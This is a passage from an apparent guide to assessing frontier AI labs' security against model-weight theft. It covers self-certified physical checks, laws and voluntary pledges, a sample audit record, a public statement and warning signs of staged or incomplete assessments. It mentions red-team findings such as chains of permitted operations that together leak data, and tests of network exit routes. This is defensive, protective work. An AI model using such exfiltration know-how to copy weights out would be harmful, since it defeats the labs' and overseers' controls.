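A lab can meet a list of security requirements and still fail to stop an attacker. The example lab's four-second approvals would satisfy a rule that two people must approve access, but they wouldn't stop a thief with one stolen login. Attackers also combine steps that look harmless separately. The SL5 draft describes a series of computing operations that are each allowed but together leak data. An assessor who checked each operation separately would miss the leak, but a red team might find it.

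Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a building meets the physical requirements. Given what happened with health records and defence contractors, an outsider should treat that decision as the lab's claim until someone independent has checked it.

### Laws and pledges

Laws can give outsiders access to information that a lab would rather keep private. The European Commission can request information about a lab's security, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors may make it easier to find an auditor, but being listed doesn't show what an auditor was allowed to see at a particular lab. The White House accord with AI companies and labs' pledges to accept embedded evaluators are voluntary.

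Mitch and colleagues judged that government-enforced standards would bring the most security and compliance, at the greatest cost to companies. They ranked conditions on federal contracts next, then industry-run certification, and self-regulation last. The accord and the pledges are closest to the bottom of that ranking. In some cases they could still reveal more than a legal request for documents, because an evaluator working alongside employees can see what they do.

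These rules are new and can change quickly, so an assessor should read the current text before relying on them. The most useful things to check are who chooses the auditor, who reads the report, and whether the audit covers the training systems and stored weights or only the customer product.

### How to report the result

An assessment should produce a private record and a shorter public statement. The record needs enough detail for another assessor to repeat the work. At the example lab, part of it might look like this:

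| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Both sites, the fibre line and the office network, but not the chip suppliers |
| Access granted | Permissions for all accounts, settings for every known exit, two days at each site |
| Access refused | The site operator's records on how it vets technicians |
| Methods | Software check of all 200 accounts, timed file transfers through every known exit, interviews with nine night-shift engineers |
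| Date | 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| Conditions | Valid until the lab adds a site, changes the operator or alters an exit, and for no more than a year |

Assessors are most likely to leave out the third row, because it can embarrass both them and the lab. That row matters a lot here, because without the vetting records the assessor can't say much about the technician, however well the timed transfers went.

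*AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, recommends repeating assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A year is a long time for a frontier lab, because technicians replace parts every day and the models available to attackers can improve a great deal in a few months. The conditions should therefore be specific enough for the lab to notice when one of them fails.

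The public statement should give the conclusion and the assessor's confidence in it, without the details an attacker could use:

> Tests in November 2026 found no network route by which someone could copy the model out of either site in less than a week. Confidence is high for the owned cluster and moderate for the leased site. The tests did not cover the theft of drives. The conclusion expires on 20 November 2027, or earlier if the lab adds a site, changes the operator or alters its network exits.

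This tells customers and governments what the assessor established without identifying the exits, their speeds or the people interviewed. The sentence about drives gives thieves a hint, so if the assessor has found a serious weakness there, they could delay publication for a fixed period, say 90 days, while the lab repairs it. Leaving the sentence out would be worse, because readers would assume that the tests covered every kind of theft.

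Someone reading another person's assessment should look out for these signs of poor work:

- The lab chose which machines, records and employees the assessor saw.
- The tests covered one zone, such as the customers' gateway, but the conclusion covers the whole lab.
- Nobody with recent knowledge of attackers contributed, yet the report says which attacks are likely.
- The report has no date, or the lab has changed something important since.
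- The report lists no refusals and doesn't state that the lab refused nothing.
- The evidence is a general security certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* advises checking whether the audit behind such a certificate covered risks specific to AI.

Staged access is the hardest of these to spot, because the report may be accurate about everything the assessor saw. It helps to ask how much notice the lab had before each check. With a week's warning, the example lab could find the spare disk, cancel the forgotten permissions and tell everyone to spend at least a minute on each approval.
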